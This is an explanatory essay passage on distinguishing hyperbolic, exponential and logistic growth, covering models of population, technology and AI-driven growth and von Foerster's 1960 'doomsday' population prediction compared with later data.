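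Logistic growth is even harder to recognise early on. In the example with a ceiling of 10, an exponential growing at 1.85% a year stays within about 1% of the logistic for the first 50 years. By then the quantity is two and a half times its starting value and a quarter of its ceiling. Since an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, data with errors of a few percent would be consistent with any ceiling from 10 upwards.

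Modis compares a logistic with the exponential it resembled early on. The exponential exceeds the logistic's current size y by a fraction y/(K − y), where K is the ceiling. This excess is 11% when the logistic is at a tenth of its ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling and 100% at half. (Modis calls these percentages shares of the ceiling, but they are shares of the current size.) He takes 15% as the point where nobody could still confuse the two curves, and concludes that the ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

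That threshold is optimistic because it assumes that the original exponential is known exactly. In Modis's own example, cumulative oil production in the United States, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic, although production had by then reached around 20% of the fitted ceiling. If no deviation is visible yet, the data can at most show that the ceiling isn't close, not how far away it is or whether it exists.

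*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) demonstrates this with simulated logistic growth. When the data came only from the early and middle parts of the curve, the confidence region for the growth rate r and the carrying capacity K was extremely wide and the best estimate relatively poor. When r and the starting size were estimated instead, the same kind of data gave a tighter region than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve. Early measurements are therefore more useful for estimating the growth rate than the final size.

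Ge and colleagues also fitted a single logistic to AI time horizons, which are measured by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The fit to 15 leading models put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. It minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons had by far the most influence. They didn't present the fit as a firm forecast, and wrote that data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

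The next model released after the analysis did not follow the fitted curve, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the predicted ceiling first among those called too early. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still describes METR's series as exponential with data through May 2026. This is evidence against an inflection point in June 2025, but not against a later one. The Astral Codex Ten post also cites solar power forecasts that predicted almost every year that installations would level off, while installations kept growing.

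Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far when nobody understands the process behind it. This gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. The rule is openly based on a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't describe the shape of the curve, and the result depends on the start date chosen for the trend.

### Relative growth against size

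Plotting the relative growth rate, y'/y, against size shows how the curves differ. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth a line that falls to zero at K, and hyperbolic growth a rising line that would pass through the origin if extended backwards. The bounded hyperbola gives an arch. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) uses this plot to argue that a hyperbola has no transition from slow to fast growth, because the rising line has no break.

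Making the plot requires estimating each growth rate from a pair of measurements, by dividing the change in the logarithm of the size by the time between them. This magnifies errors. If each measurement is independently off by about 1%, the rate calculated from measurements a year apart is typically off by 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as a growth rate of 2%. With measurements ten years apart, the error is only 0.14 percentage points, but the plot has fewer data points and may miss a short peak.

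The same growth rates can be used to estimate the exponent. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* suggests plotting the reciprocal of the relative growth rate against time to check whether the rate rises hyperbolically. If y' = ky^p with p above 1, this reciprocal is (p − 1)(t* − t), a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date t*. Its slope is −(p − 1), so it falls by one year per year if p is 2 and by half a year per year if p is 1.5.

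### The reciprocal against time

The other plot shows 1/y against time and can be drawn without calculating growth rates. The hyperbola appears as a straight line that reaches zero at t*, while the exponential's curve never reaches zero. The logistic's curve flattens out towards 1/K. The bounded hyperbola starts close to a straight line, then bends to level off at 1/K. In the example, its value of 1/y in year 40 is 0.27, compared with 0.2 for the unbounded hyperbola.

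A curve can also have a singularity without its reciprocal being a straight line. The pseudo-hyperbolic curve, y'/y = a + by with a and b both positive, is an example. According to *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017), its reciprocal bends towards −b/a. Because this limit is negative, the reciprocal crosses zero on the way, and y becomes infinite at that moment. Fitting a straight line to the early part of the reciprocal would put the singular date too early, because the reciprocal gets less steep as it falls.

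*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) states that a falling straight line identifies a hyperbola uniquely if the data are good and cover a sufficiently large range. Both conditions matter because taking reciprocals distorts the errors. A small error e in y shifts 1/y by about e/y², so an error of 0.05 shifts 1/y by 0.05 when y is 1 but by only 0.0005 when y is 10. With a 5% error at both values, the shifts are 0.05 and 0.005, which still differ by a factor of ten.

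The smallest values thus influence the line most, and in a long historical series they are usually also the oldest and least certain. Suppose someone draws a line through the reciprocals of the 2% hyperbola's sizes in year 0 and year 25. The line should reach zero in year 50, but it does so in year 45.5 if the first size is 10% too low, and in year 55.6 if it is 10% too high. Random errors also raise the reciprocals on average. If a true size of 1 is equally likely to appear as 0.8 or 1.2, the reciprocals are 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04.

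At the other end of the plot, large values crowd together near zero and serious deviations look small. In year 49 the hyperbola has size 50. A measured size of 25 would be wrong by half but lie only 0.02 above the line, on a graph that starts at 1. *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016) recommends reciprocals because they make even small deviations from a hyperbola easy to notice. This is true for small values, but large values need a different display. The paper also plots its data on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error looks about the same at every size. Weighting each point can correct the imbalance when fitting the straight line, using y² if the percentage errors are equal or y⁴ if the absolute errors are equal.

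## What kind of feedback makes growth proportional to the square of size?

If the reciprocal of a quantity falls in a straight line over time, that is evidence that the quantity grew hyperbolically, but it does not explain why. In a population, the relative growth rate, ky, is the number of new members that each existing member adds per year. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires a mechanism that makes each member more productive as the population grows.

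### Meetings between pairs

The simplest feedback of this kind comes from meetings between two members. In a group of n, each member can pair with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2 if n is large. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If every pair meets equally often, regardless of the group's size, and a fixed share of meetings produces a new member, the group's growth rate is proportional to n².

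Real groups often break this rule because their members have limited time. Someone who can manage ten meetings a week has ten whether they live in a village or a large city, so n people have 5n meetings a week and growth is only exponential. Animals too rare to find mates easily may reproduce roughly in proportion to n² for a while. Once every female finds a mate, the length of a pregnancy limits births, and growth becomes exponential.

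The meetings also have to enlarge the group. Doubling the number of telephone subscribers roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, but the number of subscribers would follow y' = ky² only if each possible connection attracted new subscribers at a constant rate.

Chemistry has a physical version of pairwise growth. In autocatalysis, a substance speeds up its own formation. Suppose a molecule of X can turn a molecule of feedstock F into another X, which chemists write as F + X → 2X. The speed is proportional to the concentrations of the molecules that have to meet, so with x and f as the two concentrations, x' = cfx. If someone keeps topping up the feedstock so that f stays constant, X grows exponentially. In second-order autocatalysis, two molecules of X have to act together, F + 2X → 3X, and the equation becomes

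x' = cfx².

If the feedstock f stays constant, this is y' = ky², where k = cf. In a closed vessel, every new molecule of X uses up one of F, so x + f equals a constant K. Substituting K − x for f gives x' = cx²(K − x), the bounded hyperbolic growth of the burning match. The same substitution turns first-order autocatalysis into the logistic equation.

Three molecules rarely collide at the same moment, so a second-order reaction usually takes an intermediate step. Two X molecules join into a pair, and the pair then converts the feedstock. While most molecules are still single, the number of pairs is proportional to x². Once almost all have paired, there are about half as many pairs as molecules, so growth becomes exponential even with unlimited feedstock.

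### Kremer's model of inventors and users

People can also benefit from one another without meeting, by using one another's inventions. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models world population by combining this fact with Thomas Malthus's view that the available technology limits how many people can live.

Let L be the population and A the level of technology. A fixed amount of land yields the output

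Y = A·L^α,

where α is between 0 and 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is Y/L = A·L^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. Kremer assumes that the population grows when output per person is above a subsistence level m and shrinks when it is below, and that it adjusts immediately. Output per person therefore always equals m:

A·L^(α−1) = m, so L = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

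With α = 2/3, a value Kremer uses for illustration, the exponent 1/(1 − α) is 3. Doubling the level of technology then supports eight times as many people.

The second half of the model concerns inventions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and an invention raises the level of technology by a certain percentage. This gives

A' = B·L·A,

where B measures how inventive each person is. Because L is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1 − α), its relative growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times that of A. The relative growth rate of A is BL, so

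L'/L = B·L/(1 − α)

and therefore

L' = (B/(1 − α))·L².

This is y' = ky² with k = B/(1 − α). If a billion people improve technology by 0.1% a year and α = 2/3, the population grows by 0.3% a year. Two billion people improve technology by 0.2% a year, and the population grows by 0.6%. The singularity occurs 1/0.003, or about 333, years after the population was one billion.

Growth is proportional to L² because one factor of L is the number of inventors and the other is the number of people who use each invention. Sandberg presents a variant in which technology multiplies labour instead of output, which changes the constant to B(1 − α)/α but leaves the square.

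### What happens without each assumption

**More people have more ideas.** In *Growth and Ideas* (2004), Charles Jones traces this point to the English economist William Petty, who argued in 1682 that a group of 4 million people is more likely to include an ingenious person than a group of 400. If technology instead improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, both would grow exponentially.

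The number of ideas doesn't have to be proportional to the number of people. People in a large population may duplicate one another's work, or they may be more inventive per person because cities allow closer contact and more specialisation. Kremer covers both cases by replacing L with L^ψ in the equation for technology, which changes the exponent in the population equation from 2 to 1 + ψ. If duplication were so severe that doubling the population raised the rate of invention by only 41%, ψ would be 1/2 and the exponent 1.5, which still produces a singularity.

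One objection is that some populous countries have invented little. Kremer replies that poverty may reduce inventiveness. If so, a policy that adds people can lower income and, in principle, total invention. With α = 2/3, total invention would fall only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. In the long run of his simple model, population grows only when technology can already support more people at income m, so income and inventiveness per person stay constant.

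**Everyone shares the ideas.** Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use leaves no less for others. If each invention could help only a fixed number of people, there would be no second factor of L, and growth would be exponential. If the world consisted of ten isolated regions of equal size, each would still grow hyperbolically, but at a tenth of the proportional rate of a connected world, because each would have only a tenth of the inventors.

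Sharing also rules out testing the model by comparing large and small countries that trade ideas. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. The comparison works only between societies that had no contact.

The singularity depends on the assumption that food limits the population. If the population stayed the same size whatever the state of technology, A' = BLA would give exponential growth in technology and no singularity. The singularity depends just as much on the population adjusting immediately to technology, but people can't have children arbitrarily fast. In the fuller version of his model, Kremer lets population growth rise with income while people are poor, peak at some income, and decline as they become richer.

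If the population can then grow by at most 2% a year and α is 2/3, it falls behind technology once technology improves by more than about 0.67% a year. Income per person then rises more quickly and passes the level at which population growth peaks, so population growth slows. The model thus predicts that population growth accelerates and then slows, even without famine or exhausted resources.

Technology can continue to accelerate after that. If population growth settles at a constant positive rate, the number of inventors grows exponentially, and so does the relative growth rate of technology. Technology then grows double-exponentially. If the population levels off, technology grows exponentially. In both cases, a limit on human reproduction is enough to prevent a singularity in this model.

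### Korotayev's rising ceiling

The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev's model has the same loop but lets the population lag behind technology. As Sandberg summarises it, population N and technology T follow

N' = a(bT − N)N

T' = cNT.

The first equation is logistic, with a ceiling, bT, that rises with technology. The second is Kremer's rule for inventions, which makes the ceiling rise faster when there are more people.

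To find out what the two equations do together, suppose that N and T both grow hyperbolically towards the same date t*. Each then has the relative growth rate 1/(t* − t). The second equation says that T'/T = cN, so

N = 1/(c(t* − t)).

This is the solution of N' = cN². The first equation says that N'/N = a(bT − N), which has to equal cN as well. Solving for the ratio of population to ceiling gives

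N/(bT) = a/(a + c).

The population therefore stays at a constant fraction, a/(a + c), of a ceiling that itself grows hyperbolically. If the population starts below this fraction, it grows faster than the ceiling, and if it starts above, it grows more slowly. In both cases the fraction moves towards a/(a + c), so the population approaches the same kind of curve.

With a = 0.06, b = 1 and c = 0.02, the population stays at three quarters of the ceiling. If it starts at 1 under a ceiling of 1.33, it follows the 2% hyperbola of the earlier examples. In year 25 the population reaches 2 and the ceiling 2.67. If inventions stopped then, the growth rate would fall and the population would level off at 2.67. Logistic growth can therefore look unlimited while its ceiling keeps rising.

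When a is very large compared with c, the population almost reaches the ceiling, as in Kremer's simple model. Korotayev's equations also have that model's biological weakness, because they don't limit how fast people can multiply. One year before t*, the population in the example would have to grow at 100% a year.

Sandberg reports that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s still fits the general model. He argues that parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, so further progress depends more on existing technology than on the number of people. This could explain why technology keeps improving, but not why it should continue towards a singularity. With N constant, T' = cNT gives only exponential growth, and hyperbolic growth would need T to have a power above 1 in that equation.

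### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer and Korotayev both assume that an inventor adds the same percentage to technology however advanced it already is. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this conflicts with the history of industrialised economies. Models of this kind predict faster growth when more people do research, and the data did not show it. He proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on population growth. His later *Growth and Ideas* gives a simple version of the equation for ideas. With R researchers, it is

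A' = B·R·A^φ.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers, who stand on the shoulders of their predecessors. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, as in a pond where every fish caught leaves fewer to catch. The relative growth rate is

A'/A = B·R/A^(1−φ).

If φ = 1, as in Kremer's model, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth in knowledge. If φ were 2, the same number would produce y' = ky², because each increase in knowledge would raise its percentage growth rate.

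Jones considers values of φ below 1 more realistic. A^(1−φ) then rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth. This happens even when φ is between 0 and 1 and each researcher finds more new ideas per year than before, because the yearly additions grow by a smaller percentage than the stock of knowledge. For example, with φ = 1/2 and initial growth of 2% a year, knowledge takes 41 years to double, then 59 years, then 83. With φ = 0, each researcher adds a fixed amount every year and knowledge grows linearly.

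Steady exponential growth then requires ever more researchers. If their number grows at rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at n/(1 − φ). With φ = 1/2, the number of researchers has to grow by 1% a year to sustain 2% growth in knowledge.

Computer chips show how large the effect can be. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a 2020 study by Jones, Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 45 years, research effort grew by roughly 6.4% a year, while density grew by about 35%. These rates correspond to φ of about 0.8 in Jones's equation, which means that earlier progress helped chip designers a great deal, but not enough for a constant number of them to keep density growing at the same rate.

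It is less certain that φ is below 1 for technology as a whole. Kremer notes that φ could still be 1 if temporary factors or poor measurement explain why productivity growth did not speed up after the Second World War.

A value below 1 doesn't by itself prevent a hyperbola, because the number of researchers may rise with technology. Kremer combined Jones's equation with his own rule that population fills whatever room technology creates. The exponent for population then becomes

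p = 2 − (1 − φ)(1 − α).

The exponent on population is exactly 2 only when φ = 1. With φ = 0 and α = 2/3 it is 5/3, so the singularity remains even though each inventor adds only a fixed amount to technology. With the same α, growth would become exponential only if φ fell to −2. For that to happen, ideas would have to get harder to find very quickly, because doubling technology produces eight times as many inventors.

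Kremer's combined equation also shows that a hyperbolic population curve alone can't prove that people caused the acceleration. If technology grew in proportion to A⁴ regardless of population, a population at subsistence would also grow in proportion to L². Kremer rejects this alternative because he says A doubled after the war, which would have made technology's percentage growth rate eight times as high. He concedes that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then dropped below 1, but finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

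### Feedback between capital and ideas

Once richer people have fewer children, better technology no longer produces more inventors. Machines that invent could restore this feedback, because a richer economy can build more of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (first circulated in 2017), examines when this leads to a singularity with a constant population.

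Let M be the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Capital and labour produce goods, and people invest a fixed share s of the output while a fraction d of the capital wears out each year:

Y = A^σ·M^α·L^(1−α)

M' = sY − dM.

Capital also helps to produce ideas:

A' = c·M^β·A^φ.

Here c depends on the fixed number of researchers. The exponent σ measures how strongly better technology raises output. Aghion and colleagues interpret α as the share of tasks in goods production that machines do, and β as the corresponding share in research. All three exponents α, β and φ are below 1. The condition for a singularity is

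γ = σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1.

The first factor measures how strongly technology raises capital. If technology rose by 1% and stayed there, the extra output would allow more investment until capital settled σ/(1 − α) percent higher. The second factor measures how strongly capital raises technology. If capital rose by 1% and stayed there, technology would in the long run be β/(1 − φ) percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Their product is γ, so an initial 1% gain in technology leads to a further gain of γ percent after one turn of the loop. If γ is above 1, each turn adds more than the one before.

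The chapter's original proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It replaces capital with u = M^(1−α) and technology with v = A^(1−φ), which removes each quantity's diminishing effect on its own growth. Leaving out wear and tear, the equations become

u' = c₁v^n, with n = σ/(1 − φ)

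v' = c₂u^m, with m = β/(1 − α).

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that u^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to v^(n+1). Substituting this into the second equation makes v' proportional to v to the power m(n + 1)/(m + 1). That power is above 1 exactly when mn, which equals γ, is above 1, and any power above 1 gives a singularity. Capital depreciation can delay the singularity but not prevent it, because ideas don't depreciate in this model and keep raising investment.

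Jones's note uses α = β = φ = 1/2, so machines do half the tasks in both sectors and ideas get harder to find. The second factor is then 1 and the first is 2σ, so the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1/2. The table shows technology over time for three values of σ, ignoring wear and tear. In each case, technology starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year at first, with starting capital chosen to give the solution a simple formula.

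| | σ = 1/4 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop strengths | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Technology in year t | (1 + t/400)⁸ | e^(0.02t) | (1 − t/200)⁻⁴ |
| Year 50 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Year 100 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 16 |
| Year 150 | 12.8 | 20 | 256 |
| Year 200 | 25.6 | 55 | infinite |
| Growth rate in year 150 | 1.5% | 2% | 8% |

With σ = 1/4, growth never stops, but the growth rate keeps falling. With σ = 1, the growth rate doubles by year 100 and doubles again by year 150. The three curves are still close together in year 50, although only one of them has a singularity. Technology in the last column follows y' = 0.02y^1.25. A loop strength above 1 is therefore enough for a singularity, but it doesn't make growth proportional to the square of size.

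The feedback loop closes only if both paths respond. If machines did all the work of producing goods while technology improved at a fixed rate, the growth rate of output would rise exponentially, without a singularity. If machines instead did all the research and people produced the goods, α would be 0 and β would be 1. With σ = 1, the condition reduces to φ > 0. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might master a body of knowledge too large for any human, but it would still be searching the same set of possible ideas. If φ is zero or negative, even fully automated research of this kind produces no singularity.

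The condition γ > 1 also assumes that more capital can always compensate for less labour. With α = 1/2, for instance, doubling capital makes up for halving the workforce, however few workers remain. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, those that machines can't do eventually hold back everything else, and growth doesn't explode unless machines can do them all. If tasks are easier to substitute, accumulating capital can produce a singularity even without further automation. The condition therefore applies to the borderline between these cases. Aghion and colleagues regard the harder-to-substitute case as the natural one, and they caution that computing speed rose by a factor of about 100 billion after the Second World War without accelerating economic growth.

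## Does the history of world population follow the curve?

World population is the best-known example of growth described by y' = ky². It followed the curve fairly closely from the middle of the eighteenth century until about 1975. After that, the population's growth rate fell instead of continuing to rise as the equation predicts. Whether population followed the curve before 1700 depends on which estimates of ancient populations are used, because for some dates they differ by a factor of four.

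### The prediction of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960) that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

The logistic equation, which describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles well, assumes that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this assumption suits creatures that can't communicate well. In game theory terms, each of these creatures plays against all the others, and one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger coalition may cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people.

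This argument gives a direction but no particular equation. As a tentative choice, they made the relative growth rate proportional to a power of the population N:

N'/N = c·N^(1/q)

They fitted a curve of the form constant/(t* − t)^q, estimating q from the data. This curve solves y' = ky^p with p = 1 + 1/q.

For data they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

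N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(t* − t)^0.99, with t* = 2026.87.

The stated uncertainty was 5.5 years for the date and 0.009 for the power q = 0.99, and the population estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. This value of q gives an exponent p of 2.01, so growth was almost exactly proportional to the square of population. The fraction 0.87 of a year corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, which was included as a joke because the fit could not determine the date to the day.

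The formula implies a doubling time of (1 − 2^(−1/q))·(t* − t). With q = 0.99, that is 0.503 times the years left until t*, close to the factor of one half for an exact square. The article gives the factor as 0.445, which must be an error. In 1960, with about 66 years left, the correct factor gives a doubling time of 33 years, while the printed factor gives 29.

Von Foerster and colleagues trusted the date because they extrapolated only 4% beyond their last observation, counting years from the birth of Christ. But on their curve, the population doubles once in the first 33 of the remaining 66 years and infinitely many times in the last 33.

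Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't expect the population to become infinite. TIME (1960) reported that he used the equation to get attention, and that he wanted governments to hold population steady through measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. He called this control mechanism a "peoplo-stat". The article warned that without it, people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

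### The letters in *Science*

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists an exchange that lasted three decades. *Science* printed letters from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite, from Howland and from Shinbrot in March 1961, and one from the demographer Ansley Coale in June. Von Foerster and his co-authors answered both times, and their reply to Coale took up six pages, one more than the original article. In 1962 they wrote again, on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". A projection is a calculation of what follows from assumed birth and death rates, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

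The two sides disagreed about what drives population. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality and expected growth to slow. The natural scientists held that people increase their own resources by communicating, and they accepted the acceleration in the historical figures as real.

Critics also objected that human populations can't grow arbitrarily fast, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts. The formula's relative growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it passes 4% in 2002 and 10% in 2017, and reaches 100% in late 2025. Few countries have ever sustained even 4% through births. The objection therefore rules out the last quarter-century of the curve, but it doesn't establish how much earlier population would depart from it.

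### Ahead until the 1990s

The table compares the 1960 formula with the UN's estimates as revised in 2024.

| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Population compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the supposedly alarmist formula predicted. When James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, the population was about half a billion above the curve. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz put the population at just past 4 billion and mentioned people who thought it had already reached its ceiling. Umpleby's 1987 letter was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".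 The population passed 5 billion that year, against 4.7 billion on the curve. According to IBTimes UK, the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections.

In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, Fowler (1983) argued that estimates of world population follow an equation in which growth is proportional to the square of the population, and used the equation to calculate how many hominoids have ever been born.

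The curve overtook the population around 1993 or 1994, about halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK says the population began to fall behind in 1993, while Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still ahead in 1994. The difference is too small to matter. Moffett (1994), in *Population Question Revisited*, gave a population of about 5.6 billion, and the formula gives the same figure for the start of that year. By 1997 the two had clearly separated, with Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) putting the population at 5.8 billion and the formula giving 6.2 billion.

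In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the world has about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives 1.7 trillion.

### The break came twenty years earlier

Comparing population sizes makes the curve seem more accurate than it was, because a population that is ahead of the curve can grow too slowly for years before it falls behind. The equation specifies a growth rate, and actual growth fell below that rate much sooner. Between 1960 and 1975, population grew by an average of 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. From 1975 to 1990 it grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.3%. When Umpleby wrote in 1987, the population's lead over the curve had been shrinking for about a decade.

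Moffett puts the peak of the growth rate at 2.1%, in the 1960s. Under y' = ky², the growth rate y'/y equals ky, so it rises whenever the population does. The equation therefore stopped applying once the rate began to fall while the population was still rising, whatever the value of k. Population kept growing quickly for decades, partly because so many people in poorer countries were young and had yet to have children.

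Demographers call the underlying change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food supply, sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly because birth rates are still high. Later, families have fewer children and growth slows. World fertility fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024, close to the roughly 2.1 at which a population eventually stops growing.

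This is roughly what von Foerster and colleagues asked for. They calculated that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now a little under half its 1960 level. Some governments, most notably China's, pressed parents hard to have fewer children, but fertility also fell in countries that applied no pressure. The population is still growing because people live longer than in 1960 and the large generations born before fertility fell are still having children.

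Doubling times show how far population growth has departed from the hyperbola. By Discover's figures, population slightly more than doubled between 1650 and 1850, from half a billion to 1.13 billion, and slightly more than doubled again by 1950, to 2.5 billion. The next doubling took 37 years, to 1987. On a hyperbola, the one after that would take roughly 20 years, but the UN's 2024 projections put it at over 70. They have the population reaching 10 billion around 2060, peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declining slowly.

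The demographer Wolfgang Lutz concluded in 1997, according to Discover, that world population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years and would probably never double again. His forecast is close to the UN's current one. Extrapolating exponential growth would also have been wrong, though by less. Keyfitz noted that at the growth rate of the 1970s, the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050.

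### Attempts to round off the curve

Some researchers have kept the hyperbola for the past and changed its ending. The simplest change is to add a ceiling, as in the bounded hyperbola. Willms added the data since 1960, found that the extended data no longer support the original model, and proposed logistic-type equations with adjustable powers. These fit better, but they have five free parameters, and their future ceiling depends largely on how the curve bends near the end of the data.

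The physicist Sergey Kapitza changed the formula for the speed of growth. On a hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t* − t)², which becomes infinite at t*. Kapitza added a constant below the line:

N' = C/((t* − t)² + w²)

Far from the singular date t*, w hardly matters and the growth is hyperbolic. The yearly increase reaches its maximum of C/w² at t*, then falls symmetrically. The population follows an S-shaped curve with its inflection point at t*, halfway to a ceiling of πC/w. In *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, a 2006 report to the Club of Rome, Kapitza calls this change a demographic revolution.

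In 1996 Kapitza expected the yearly addition to world population to peak around 2007, and he later revised this to 2000. It peaked around 1990. His curve had the right general shape, an acceleration followed by an inflection, but the inflection came ten to seventeen years too late.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes a further objection. The reciprocal of population from about 1800 to 2000 lies close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. In Kapitza's equation, the inflection point has to fall on that same date, and it had already passed. Yakovenko rounds off the reciprocal instead:

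1/N = √((t* − t)² + w²)/C

With C at 263 billion person-years and w at 32 years, the reciprocal reaches its minimum in 2030 and no longer falls to zero. Population therefore peaks that year, at 8.23 billion. Yakovenko notes that w implies a shortest growth time of 64 years, roughly a human lifetime, and suggests that growth can't accelerate beyond that.

The fit looks good for population sizes from 1700 to 2023 but is poor for growth rates. In the rounded formula, the relative growth rate peaks at only 1.6% a year in 1998, w years before t*. The real rate peaked at 2.1% more than thirty years earlier. The world's population has also already reached the predicted maximum, yet it is still growing by more than 0.8% a year, about twice the formula's rate for 2026.

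The decline after the peak is even harder to believe. The curve is symmetric, so it falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. Even if deaths rose from about 60 million a year to 90 million, births would have to average 15 million a year, compared with about 130 million now. Yakovenko acknowledges that the peak could come a decade or two later. But the date and the decline both come from the symmetry of the chosen function, which contains no information about births.

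The 2030 date is also uncertain, partly because it depends on the choice of function. Yakovenko points out that the rounded curve can't follow the data after 2000 if the singular date is 2040 or 2050, whatever the value of w. An earlier version, Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put the singular date at 2026. Johansen and Sornette had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. In the notation of the 1960 formula, the fitted powers q were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which correspond to p of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88. Changing the date by ten years therefore changes q by 0.13, about fourteen times the uncertainty that von Foerster and colleagues gave for it.

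### A million years of estimates

Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. He found that over most of history the growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as his model of inventors and users predicts.

World population growth certainly accelerated. If the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC had multiplied at 2% a year, there would have been more than a billion within three centuries, so early growth must have been much slower than that. The equation y' = ky² makes a stronger claim, that the percentage growth rate is proportional to population size. Plotting one against the other can make this relation look more accurate than it is. The population was below one billion until about 1800, so the points for all earlier periods lie close together in one corner of the graph, where growth rates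 are tiny, and a few points from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely determine the fitted line.

The reciprocal of the population gives a more even test, because under y' = ky² it falls by k every year. The table gives k for successive periods, as the growth rate per billion people. The populations up to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, Kremer's main source for the years since 10,000 BC. The later ones come from the UN, except the last, which comes from the World Bank.

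| Period | Population at start and end, millions | k, % a year per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 1.0 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 4.5 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 1.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.21 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.28 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.39 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.52 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,020 | 0.47 |
| 1960–1975 | 3,020 to 4,070 | 0.57 |
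| 1975–1990 | 4,070 to 5,330 | 0.39 |
| 1990–2023 | 5,330 to 8,060 | 0.19 |

The 1960 formula corresponds to k of a little over 0.5. The actual value stayed close to that from 1750 to 1975, while population grew more than fivefold. Before 1750, k varied widely. It was several times higher while farming spread and the first states formed, and it fell to less than half the modern value in the first millennium AD. A single hyperbola for all of history averages over these changes, and the errors are invisible on an ordinary graph because the early populations were so small.

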